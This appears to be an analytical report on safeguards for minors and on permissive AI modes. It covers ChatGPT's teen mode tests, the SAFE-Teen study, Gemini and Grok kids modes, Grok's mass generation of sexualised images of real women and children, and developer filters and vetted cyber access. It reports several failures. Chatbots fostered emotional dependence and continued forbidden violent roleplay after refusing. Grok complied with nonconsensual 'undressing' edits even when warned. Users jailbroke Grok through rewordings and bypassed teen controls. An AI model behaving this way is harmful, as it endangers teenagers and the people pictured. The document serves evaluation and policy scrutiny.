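The same OpenAI report includes the company's first published scores for how well its models meet its standards for users under 18. Higher scores are better.

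| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |

OpenAI describes the results for age-restricted goods and sexual content as gains, but also says it observed no statistically significant differences, so even the large changes may be due to chance. It deliberately chose difficult cases, so a score of 0.808 does not mean that ChatGPT mishandles one in five ordinary conversations about eating. It also tested the models without the extra safeguards in the finished product.

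OpenAI's high score for self-harm is compatible with the institute's poor result. OpenAI's content tests mainly check whether a reply contains something the company's policies forbid, and the institute agrees that ChatGPT generally did not give teenagers methods of self-harm. But a reply can withhold a method and still fail to tell a suicidal teenager where to get help.

### Romance, violence and friendship

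In the institute's tests, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay both before and after the launch, so the launch did not create this protection. The refusals depended on the request being recognisable. When testers wrote as if they were already in a relationship with ChatGPT, for example by asking whether it was cheating on them, it answered as a partner.

OpenAI's rules for under-18s also forbid first-person violent roleplay, even without graphic detail. ChatGPT sometimes refused to take part in such a scene and then continued it. In one case, it narrated a father leading his daughter to safety during a shooting at a carnival. This broke OpenAI's rule, though most parents would not worry about this kind of violence.

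The launch made little difference to how ChatGPT talked about itself. OpenAI had promised that the chatbot would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. The institute sent 168 prompts about development and relationships to accounts for 13- and 17-year-olds, and most replies were functionally the same as before. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when another person posed a risk to the teenager, but rarely did so when the concern was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

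Whether the account's age was 13 or 17 made no detectable difference either, although a reply about sex or medication that suits one age may not suit the other.

### Parental alerts

Parents who have linked their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI identifies a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, or deactivates the teenager's account over violence. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained staff review concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before an alert goes out, and parents never see the conversation.

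The institute created more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent, to find out what triggers an alert. Testers posed as four teenagers: one suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. They made explicit disclosures in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert.

Two accounts that testers had used for longer did produce alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one account, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. In the second round, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, including 251 that needed a resource. This account also produced two alerts, but each arrived within an hour of testing on the topic. The alerts did not give the time of the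 conversation, which makes it harder for a parent to judge how urgent the situation is.

After seeing a draft of these findings, OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can start. It then updated its help page, which now says "up to a few hours". The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (2026), the institute's own write-up of the project, adds that alerts also failed well after three hours.

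The accounts linked for less than three hours show only that the delay exists. Because of this delay, a parent who links an account one evening out of worry may get no alerts that night. The accounts linked for longer are better evidence that the system misses explicit disclosures, but the institute does not say how many there were.

The institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history rather than on how serious a disclosure is. That may be right, but the accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for longer, so its test can't show whether the history or the length of the link mattered. The dates of the two later alerts also raise doubts. One came on 28 August, three days after the second round began. The other came on 11 September, a day after OpenAI switched on alerts for eating disorders, which it had announced on 18 August. A clearer test would link all the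 accounts a day in advance, give half a history of ordinary homework questions and half a history of distress, and then make the same disclosure on every account.

The suicidal teenager in the test lived with an abusive father and said that contacting him would put her in danger. A human reviewer might reasonably decide not to alert him, although the teenager would then need help from someone else. This could not explain the missing alerts on the other three teenagers' accounts.

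Earlier, in November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute had also found gaps when it tested OpenAI's first parental controls with a simulated teenage account. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* reports that some safeguards worked as intended, but raises concerns about delayed enforcement, exposure to risky content and purchases within the chat. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*, the testers called the protections "optional, easy to bypass" and inconsistent.

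Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, sent prompts about seven kinds of risk from a child's account and checked the linked parent's inbox for alerts. Prompts about physical harm produced alerts most often, and those about pornography and some health questions produced them intermittently. Prompts about fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations produced none. OpenAI doesn't list those four topics among the reasons for an alert, so most of the missing alerts reflect the system's narrow design rather than a fault.

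Ersoz and colleagues also found that the current system let through less harmful content than OpenAI's older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. But it often blocked harmless educational questions that came close to a sensitive topic, and parents could not see this. A parent who gets no alerts might assume that all is well while their child cannot get an answer for a biology assignment.

### Study Hours and Quiet Hours

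In Study mode, ChatGPT guides students through a problem with hints and questions instead of giving the solution. With Study Hours, a parent or teenager chooses times when new chats start in this mode. Study Hours only sets a default, though a parent could mistake it for a lock. OpenAI's announcement accurately described Study mode as "on by default" at those times.

The feature works by adding the prefix "@study" to the teenager's messages. The institute's testers found that a teenager could delete the prefix once in a chat and continue with the ordinary chatbot, without opening a settings menu or asking permission. ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it.

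When testers asked for help with an assignment in Study mode, ChatGPT often offered "Show me the answer" as an option. The option appeared in 43% of replies on the 13-year-old's account, which had Study Hours on, and in 90% on the 17-year-old's account, where the tester had turned on Study mode by typing its prefix. Choosing it usually produced the completed work, though ChatGPT occasionally declined.

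When teenagers outside Study mode seem to be taking a shortcut, OpenAI relies on a reminder that encourages them to switch to it. The reminder appeared in 91% of the tests, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% of assignments before the new version launched.

These figures describe what happens when a user wants the answer, because the testers deliberately ignored the reminder or deleted the prefix. The figures don't show how many teenagers would do the same. The research on defaults suggests that some would keep Study mode on, particularly if they had no deadline and wanted to understand the material. A teenager with an essay due in fifteen minutes has a strong motive to exit it, which takes only a few keystrokes.

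Quiet Hours prevents a teenager from opening a chat during hours that a parent chooses. The only way around it that testers found was to change the time zone on the device. The institute recommends enforcing the parent's schedule instead of following the device's clock, which OpenAI could do by using the time zone on the parent's account.

A teenager can also remove both features by unlinking the accounts. OpenAI notifies the parent but does not require the parent's consent. Unlinking is therefore harder to hide than deleting a prefix, and a teenager who expects an argument at home may decide against it. If the parent does not read the notification, the parental lock is no stronger than a default setting.

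### Chatbots with and without instructions about teenagers

A direct way to estimate r is to run the same conversations through a chatbot with and without protections for teenagers. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 18 chatbots. It compared each chatbot's ordinary behaviour with its behaviour under a system prompt, which the user doesn't see. The prompt included the user's age and instructions to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence.

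Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which started from 106 scenarios. A language model played the teenager and adapted its messages to the chatbot's replies, for up to 20 exchanges. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager, such as accepting or refusing a suggestion to talk to a parent. This produced 32,555 conversations, which a language model scored against 22 safety criteria.

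The failure rates in the table are from Mock and colleagues. The last column is the rate with the prompt divided by the rate without it, a rough estimate of r.

| Type of failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Rough value of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% | 0.58 |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% | 1 |

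The prompt greatly reduced emotional dependence, one of the problems it mentioned. It made no difference to how often chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk, such as a vague remark about not being around next month. The rate of failure to respond properly to self-harm also stayed close to 75% in the conversations where it came up.

The simple model used an illustrative r of 0.25, and the tier cut harm by 54%. With r at 0.58 and the other values unchanged, the cut would be about 31%. The cut would be 52% for emotional dependence alone and zero for missed signs of suicide risk. A company that reports one average for its teen mode could therefore hide that the mode does nothing about one of the most serious dangers.

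These estimates are only a rough guide to harm because the overall failure rate combines failures that differ greatly in seriousness. Real teen modes may also do better than these chatbots, since they can use special training, classifiers and blocked features as well as a prompt. Simulated teenagers may reveal their problems more neatly than real ones do, although clinicians helped choose a simulator that wrote realistically.

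The test also shows why a single question is a poor measure of a mode's safety. Most of the chatbots did worse when the simulated teenager pushed back, and teenagers who push back may be the ones who most need a chatbot to hold its position. When the teenager objected to a limit, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in the version without the prompt, with more than 80% of the chatbots getting worse in this way. When the teenager turned down outside help, more than 90% of the chatbots became more likely to encourage emotional dependence.

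### Gemini and Grok

Common Sense Media, to which the institute belongs, has also tested the restricted modes of Google's Gemini and of Grok. In September 2025 it rated Gemini's versions for under-13s and for teenagers "High Risk". *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) reports that the filters gave some protection but let through unsuitable material about sex, drugs and alcohol, as well as unsafe mental health advice. Both versions also failed to recognise serious mental health symptoms.

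Gemini did better at making clear what it was. Both versions told children they were talking to a computer, not a friend, and would not pretend to be someone else. They also protected privacy by not remembering conversations, but this created a risk of conflicting advice, because Gemini could not connect what a child said one day with a warning sign from the day before.

Grok's Kids Mode performed much worse. Users who gave an age under 18 in the app got only the default chat, two children's voice modes, and one companion, an animated red panda called Good Rudi. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reports that testers who used these restrictions in January 2026 still got sexualised images, sexually explicit conversation and harmful remarks about sexual violence. In long conversations, Good Rudi began to speak in the voices of Grok's adult companions and produce explicit sexual content.

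The Good Rudi result is especially troubling because removing a feature is usually more dependable than filtering its output. Grok had removed the adult companions from the teenager's menu, but their voices and behaviour came back through the one companion that remained, in a way that a short test would probably have missed.

The published summaries for Gemini and Grok describe types of failure but give no failure rates, so they can't show how often a child would encounter such failures or how much safer these modes are than the adult versions. The ratings don't allow a close comparison either. ChatGPT and Grok both received "Unacceptable Risk", the worst of five grades, although ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and Grok took part in sexually explicit conversations with teenage accounts. Under Common Sense Media's scale, even an infrequent severe harm leads to the worst grade. The institute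 has also added tougher crisis tests since it graded Gemini, so Gemini's milder grade doesn't show that it is safer than ChatGPT.

Common Sense Media is an advocacy group, and the institute receives some of its money from industry, including companies whose products it tests. The institute says it keeps full editorial control. An advocacy group may gain attention from alarming results, while a funder would prefer mild ones. The counts and quoted replies are therefore more useful than the grades, and other researchers could check them by running similar prompts.

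### The proposal to bar minors

The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work, and to treat anyone not verified as an adult as a minor. It objects to this version of the product but not to teen modes in general. On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky wrote that distinct experiences for minors were the right direction.

The tests show that the teen mode has serious faults, but they don't show that teenagers would be safer without it. That depends on what they would use instead. In the simple model, with the rough value of 0.58 for r and the other starting values, 69% of the original harm remains under a teen mode. Suppose that under a complete bar, as in the earlier example, 20% of minors passed as adults instead of 10%. The bar would then leave less harm than the teen mode only if fewer than about 62% of the blocked minors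 moved to a chatbot as harmful as the permissive version. If they moved to something worse, the limit would be lower. This calculation ignores the homework help and sound advice that blocked teenagers would lose.

Restrictions drive some users away even when they don't block access completely. One person quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* stopped using a companion chatbot after it put them in a restricted mode and asked for face verification, because they feared being hacked or identified. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to follow teenagers after a service restricts them and record which chatbots they use next.

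## Grok's permissive image generation and the limits placed on it

A teen mode does not stop other people from altering a teenager's photographs. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social media platform X used Grok to turn photos of real women and children into sexualised images. Within two weeks, X had threatened those users, limited image generation to paying subscribers, blocked some functions in certain countries and banned one kind of edit for everyone. These measures allow a rough comparison between limits on who can use a tool and limits on what it will make.

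### The Spicy setting and the public replies

People could make images with Grok in two main ways. They could use Grok Imagine, an image and video generator in Grok's own app and on its website, where they could keep the results private. They could also mention Grok's account on X in a post and ask for a picture, which the account then posted publicly.

xAI (since renamed SpaceXSI) introduced Grok Imagine's "Spicy" setting in August 2025 for adult content, including full nudity, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Users had to opt in, and the company's terms of service rely on them to declare their own age. British law requires stronger age checks than this from services that publish pornography, and in February Ofcom (2026) was considering whether to investigate xAI's checks.

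Users of the public account could reply to a stranger's photo with a request such as "put her in a transparent bikini" without switching anything on. Fortune (2026) reported that this still worked on 6 January. The practice also began at least three months before the Spicy setting existed. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, cites a May 2025 article about Grok removing women's clothes in public on X.

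In late 2025 X added a feature for editing images posted on the platform (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, The New York Times).

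All of the large counts cover images that Grok posted on X, so the Spicy setting explains little or none of them. Some coverage confused the two. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a newsletter article, says X rolled back "spicy" image generation, but X actually restricted the ordinary reply function. Even if xAI had put Spicy behind a perfect age check on 30 December, Grok's public account could have kept posting such images.

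Nobody has a comparable count for the app and website. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined about two thousand conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it showed politicians, and some showed people who may have been minors. The images were far more explicit than those on X. But this sample can't show how many such images people made in private, how many pictured real people, or how often users had turned Spicy on.

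### Three counts of the public images

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), for AI Forensics, was the earliest large analysis. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users, without selecting for content, and used Google's Gemini model to describe each one. Conger and colleagues searched 525,000 images with two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images.

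| Analysis | Period sampled | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids | 65% | 3.0 million in 11 days |

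The figures agree more closely than they appear to. Of the images Bouchaud counted as showing minimal attire, 81% showed women. Women in minimal attire therefore made up about 43% of the whole sample, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. CCDH also counted men and children, and its definition covered sexual poses as well as clothing.

The CCDH estimate has very little sampling error. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of 20,000 images were sexualised. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images in three million.

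The software's mistakes matter more. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on an AI news site, gives the F1 score of CCDH's classifier as 95%. With that score, the true total could be as low as about 2.7 million, if the classifier found every sexualised image but was wrong about nearly 10% of those it flagged, or as high as about 3.3 million, if it flagged none wrongly but missed nearly 10% of the sexualised images. A CCDH spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, but the table in The Decoder labels the results as AI-assisted.

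Bouchaud's sample was not random, so the usual margin-of-error formula does not apply. A manual check of 100 images supported the software's percentages, though a check that small could miss an error of several percentage points. Bouchaud cautions against generalising beyond the data.

The estimates for children are much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, without counting mistakes in judging age. In Bouchaud's sample, 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, and a manual review of those found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. The CCDH figure was 0.5%, but it used a broader definition and covered more of the January surge.

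Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and its criteria include ordinary swimwear, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

None of the three analyses counted the people whose photos were edited without their consent. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not separate edited photos from pictures of people who do not exist, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH's definition would also include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. Its estimate works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. The detection company Copyleaks identified roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the images it observed, according to Indicator's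 *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Copyleaks called this figure conservative, and it covered only part of what Grok posted.

Bouchaud's analysis of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok suggests that a large share of the edits were nonconsensual. About 95% of the posts were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person who mentioned Grok had not written the original post. These percentages cover all the posts, only about a quarter of which asked for an image. But "her", "remove" and "bikini" were among the most common words in the image requests, and only 6% of the images showed public figures. Most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

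Some of the people targeted were teenagers who had posted a photo of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as to be shown as a ballerina. Other users then asked Grok to sexualise or humiliate them, and it complied.

### Threats, then a paywall

X first responded by threatening users. On 3 January, Musk said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X's safety team also warned of account suspensions and legal consequences but announced no changes to Grok. Three days later, Grok was still accepting requests for transparent bikinis.

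On 9 January, or 8 January according to Conger and colleagues, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. X sells verified status with its subscriptions, and verified accounts made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics.

Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. If verified users had continued at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the number would have fallen by 78%. This reduced the risk for people whose photos might otherwise have been used. However, the paywall applied equally to a bikini edit and a picture of a cat, and subscribers could still request either. It also did not cover the app or website.

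### Blocks by country

X said in mid-January that it had blocked some functions in places where the resulting content was illegal, according to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok altogether. No figures separate the effect of these blocks from the effect of the other changes X made that week.

Users can get around country blocks with a VPN, as they could with the American pornography laws. A more basic weakness is that a block applies to the user's country, and the person in the photo may live somewhere else. The block in the Netherlands does not stop a man in a country without one from editing a photo of a woman in Amsterdam.

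On 26 March, a Dutch court prohibited X and xAI from generating or distributing sexual deepfakes of people who live in the Netherlands. The order therefore applies based on where the victim lives, not where the user is. Grok cannot check where the people in photos live, so Offlimits (2026), the Dutch centre on online abuse that brought the case, argues that xAI can no longer offer the function anywhere in the world. This is the winning side's reading of the order, but it is hard to see how a company could comply by country without knowing who is in each picture.

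### A ban on one kind of edit

In the same mid-January announcement, X said it would stop letting users ask Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Unlike the paywall, this ban also applied to subscribers.

The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% on 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics. This was slightly before X announced the ban or at the same time, as sources date the announcement to either 14 or 15 January. AI Forensics suggests that X may have introduced its filters before announcing them. Paying users may also have asked for different things from the people the paywall had shut out. If the total number of images fell by 78% and the share in minimal attire fell from 53% to 10%, the number of such images on X fell by about 96%.

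The ban did not cover Grok's app or website, which continued to make sexual images in private. On X, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The ban's wording also does not cover edits that degrade someone without exposing more skin. One user had asked Grok to dress a teenager in an SS uniform, and AI Forensics cites removing a Muslim woman's hijab as another harm that narrow definitions miss.

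An article listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* describes a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly jailbroke Grok by finding wordings its safeguards did not catch.

After X announced its restrictions, nine reporters tested Grok with a series of prompts for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok sometimes produced sexualised images even when the reporters warned it that the person had not consented. It also edited photos after they said that the people in them were abuse victims, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. These warnings made the lack of consent explicit, so in at least some of the failures Grok had the information it needed to refuse.

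At the Dutch hearing, xAI's lawyers argued that the company could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalised for the actions of malicious users. They pointed to the January safeguards, including the restriction to paying subscribers. But a demonstration in court on 9 March showed Grok still "undressing" people without their consent, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The judge accepted that X had done some work but found it unclear whether the changes were effective, according to The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines*. The court set a penalty of €100,000 a day for non-compliance, up to €10 million.

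| Control | What it limited | Routes left open | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to users, 3 January | Nothing that Grok would make | All of them | Grok still accepted bikini requests on 6 January |
| Paying users only, 9 January | Who could get images from Grok's account on X | Subscribers, the app and the website | Far fewer images, nearly all from verified accounts |
| Country blocks, mid-January | Where some functions worked | VPNs, and users in other countries | No separate measurement |
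| Ban on revealing edits, mid-January | What Grok's account would make for anyone | The app, the website and edits outside the definition | Under 10% of images showed minimal attire, but tests up to March still found failures |

Tests such as a courtroom demonstration can show that an edit is still possible, but not how often people make one. AI Forensics measured how common the images were on X, but its sample could not include edits that users kept private or shared elsewhere.

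Users could also switch from Grok to other tools. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, describes posts on X that promoted other undressing tools, including one with a question about whether readers had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Some image models run on users' own computers, where no company controls them. But Grok's public account let users make requests directly under the victim's own post, where others could see and copy them. Finding and installing another tool takes more determination than typing a short reply.

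### Whether identifying users deters them

An age check or a payment gives a company information about the user, but this helps the person in the photo only if it changes what the user does. It might, because someone who has given a name and a card number may fear that the police, an employer or the victim will find out what they made. If so, a paywall makes subscribers more careful as well as excluding people who won't pay.

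For that to work, the company has to keep a record that can be traced to a real person, and someone has to discover the image and act on it. An age check designed for privacy may leave no such record, though a payment leaves a better one. But if a subscriber makes an image in the app and never shares it, the victim will not know to report it.

Many people on X publicly asked Grok for images from accounts that seemed to identify them. Of the users who made such requests, 30% had a face in their profile picture and 27% had a first name in their username, according to Bouchaud. The faces and names may not have been their own, and Bouchaud did not separate sexual requests from harmless ones. The requests were visible to the victim and everyone else reading the thread, but this did not prevent millions of sexualised images from being made.

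Research on other kinds of online abuse gives little support to the idea that identifying users deters them. Paskuda and Lewkowicz (2016) found in *Does Anonymity Increase the Chance to Get Feedback?* that YouTube's switch from pseudonyms to a real-name policy made only small differences to how polite or rude comments were. But rude comments rarely have legal consequences, so a real name would give their writers less to fear than it would give someone making illegal images.

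Many of the incidents that people described in interviews for *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) involved abusers they knew personally, including friends and colleagues. Being known to the victim had evidently not stopped these abusers, but interviews with victims can't show how many other people were deterred by the risk of exposure.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tested the threat of punishment more directly. It examined three websites that host sexual deepfakes before and after two events in 2025. Congress made progress on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, and MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, closed. Requests for deepfakes did not fall, judged against an estimate of what they would have been without these events, based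 on the volume of other content on the same sites. This is evidence against relying on a new law or the closure of one site, but people on such forums may not expect anyone to trace them. A law might deter the same people better on a service where their identities were known.

The fall in images after X's paywall is weak evidence that identification deters abuse, because people who refused to subscribe may have objected to the price. A paywall that accepted anonymous payment might have had the same effect. A better test would compare verified and unverified accounts before 9 January, when both could make images. If identification deters abuse, verified users should have requested sexualised edits of other people less often. AI Forensics published the share of images from verified accounts and the share showing minimal attire, but not how many images fell into both groups.

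Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already illegal in Britain, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been illegal to create or request one. A user who can be traced now risks prosecution for the request itself, so users' behaviour in January may understate how much identification would deter people today. Limiting what the tool generates would also stop people who don't consider the consequences, which even a strong deterrent can't do.

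### Regulators and Grok's settings in late 2026

Ofcom, the British regulator, explained in February that it could examine whether xAI kept children away from pornography on Grok's own app and website, but could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. The Online Safety Act generally covers AI images only if they are pornographic, come from an internet search or can be shared with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom could therefore require an age check without being able to make xAI stop the tool from generating undressed images of real people.

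Ofcom has wider powers over X itself. It opened an investigation in January, and Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) records that Ofcom planned its own tests of Grok on X for February and March. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, accounts that had not proved their age could still reach age-restricted pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed the fault immediately. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without reaching findings, to concentrate on illegal content, including intimate images made without consent.

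The age-check fault was easier to deal with because Ofcom could describe it precisely and X could correct it. But it had no direct connection with the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation. Nine months after those reports, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law on illegal images. It promised another update before the end of the year.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January, and it was also unresolved in early December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. X has published three annual risk reports under the Act, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. Their sections on protecting minors mostly concern age assurance and minors' access to the platform. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An assessment focused on children's access would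 easily miss the risk of an adult using the platform's own tool on a child's photo.

AI Forensics warned in January that the Act did not cover Grok's website and apps, so pressure on X could leave the same capability available there. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have included it. The Commission's decision could settle how far that argument applies.

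In late 2026, X's January ban still restricted edits by Grok's public account. X also says that, since Ofcom intervened, it has consistently blocked age-restricted pornography for accounts that have not passed an age check. The evidence on whether the ban works is months old. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reported in October that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people who had not consented, but it was repeating a Reuters finding from February. The courtroom demonstration in March is more recent, but xAI has had months to change the software since.

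An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Like the Dutch order, it concerns what a tool does to the person in the picture, so a company cannot comply by checking the user's age. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if regulators do not enforce existing ones.

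## Developer filters, approved access and downloadable models

Developers who use a large model to build products, such as a shop's chatbot or a game with AI-written dialogue, often choose the filters for their customers. Some model providers also reserve a permissive mode for customers they have vetted. Neither kind of control applies to models that people download and run on their own computers, because no provider sees their requests.

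### Filters that developers choose

Developers' software sends requests to Google's models through the Gemini API. Google offers adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to jailbreak the model. Each filter has four settings.

| Setting | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Off | Nothing |
| Block few | Content with a high probability of being unsafe |
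| Block some | Content with a medium or high probability |
| Block most | Content with a low, medium or high probability |

The ratings reflect how likely content is to be unsafe, not how much harm it could do. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence is more violent. A developer who chooses "Block few" could therefore block obvious insults but let through a vaguer threat that does more damage. In the business version of the API, the filters also account for severity by default, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. One Google service may therefore block a sentence that another allows.

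The default has loosened. In July 2024 it was "Block some" in every category, according to an earlier version of Google's guide. By November 2025, the newer stable models blocked nothing by default in nearly every category, while most other models kept "Block some". The filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later. A developer who never chose a setting could have lost the filters by upgrading to a newer model.

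The model's training and the limits Google enforces at every setting still apply when the filters are off. But anyone using AI Studio, Google's tool for trying out its models, can adjust the filters as well as write the prompts, so a determined user can take on the developer's role.

Microsoft restricts more of its filter settings. Its Azure service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, filters violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm by severity. Any customer can set the threshold to low, medium or high, but needs approval to turn a filter partly or fully off, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. In 2024 only "managed customers" could apply, and Microsoft said it was not possible to become one. As of May 2026 most customers still could not disable the default filter, according to an answer on the support site Microsoft Learn.

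Microsoft turns some applicants down. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, a customer (nonplasmic, 2025) reported that the company had refused a request to remove filters the customer found too strict. The customer may have had a good reason for asking. Azure applies a filter by default, while Gemini's adjustable filters are off by default, but neither company's guide includes a measurement of how much harmful output its approach prevents.

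### Access that depends on identity and purpose

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers can make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could help someone repair a program or break into it. Knowing the user's age doesn't help distinguish between these purposes. OpenAI therefore relaxes some safeguards for people and organisations it has approved. The programme began in February 2026 and is now called Daybreak. OpenAI describes its tiers as follows.

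| Tier | Who can have it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Nothing |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, generally not the most recent |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the most recent models too, and access to specialised cybersecurity models |

Individuals applying for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They must also pass an identity check, which includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They need a physical security key to sign in, which makes it harder for an attacker to take over an approved account. Organisations may have to describe their security work and how they plan to use the models. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval.

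Even after approval, the looser safeguards apply only once someone turns them on. Customers may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not share their access with their own customers. OpenAI still prohibits stealing data, creating malware and running destructive tests.

Approval of this kind can restrain misuse by adults because it depends on what they do, whereas an age check stays valid whatever they do afterwards. If a security researcher attacks a hospital, they have broken the conditions of approval and OpenAI can withdraw it. The researcher has also given OpenAI a name and may risk losing their career.

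Suppose 10,000 adults apply for a permissive mode and 50 of them intend to cause harm. An age check would admit all 50, giving them a combined 600 months of access over a year. A review that rejected 80% of them would cut this to 120 months. Adding monitoring that caught each of the remaining ten after a month would cut it to ten months, while monitoring without any review would leave 50 months. But if the review also wrongly rejected 10% of the honest applicants, it would shut out 995 people.

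In this example monitoring achieves more than the review, but only if the provider can see what users are doing. OpenAI has said that it may limit access for customers whose data it does not retain. Monitoring also helps less when one session is enough to do the damage, because closing an attacker's account doesn't repair a network they have already broken into.

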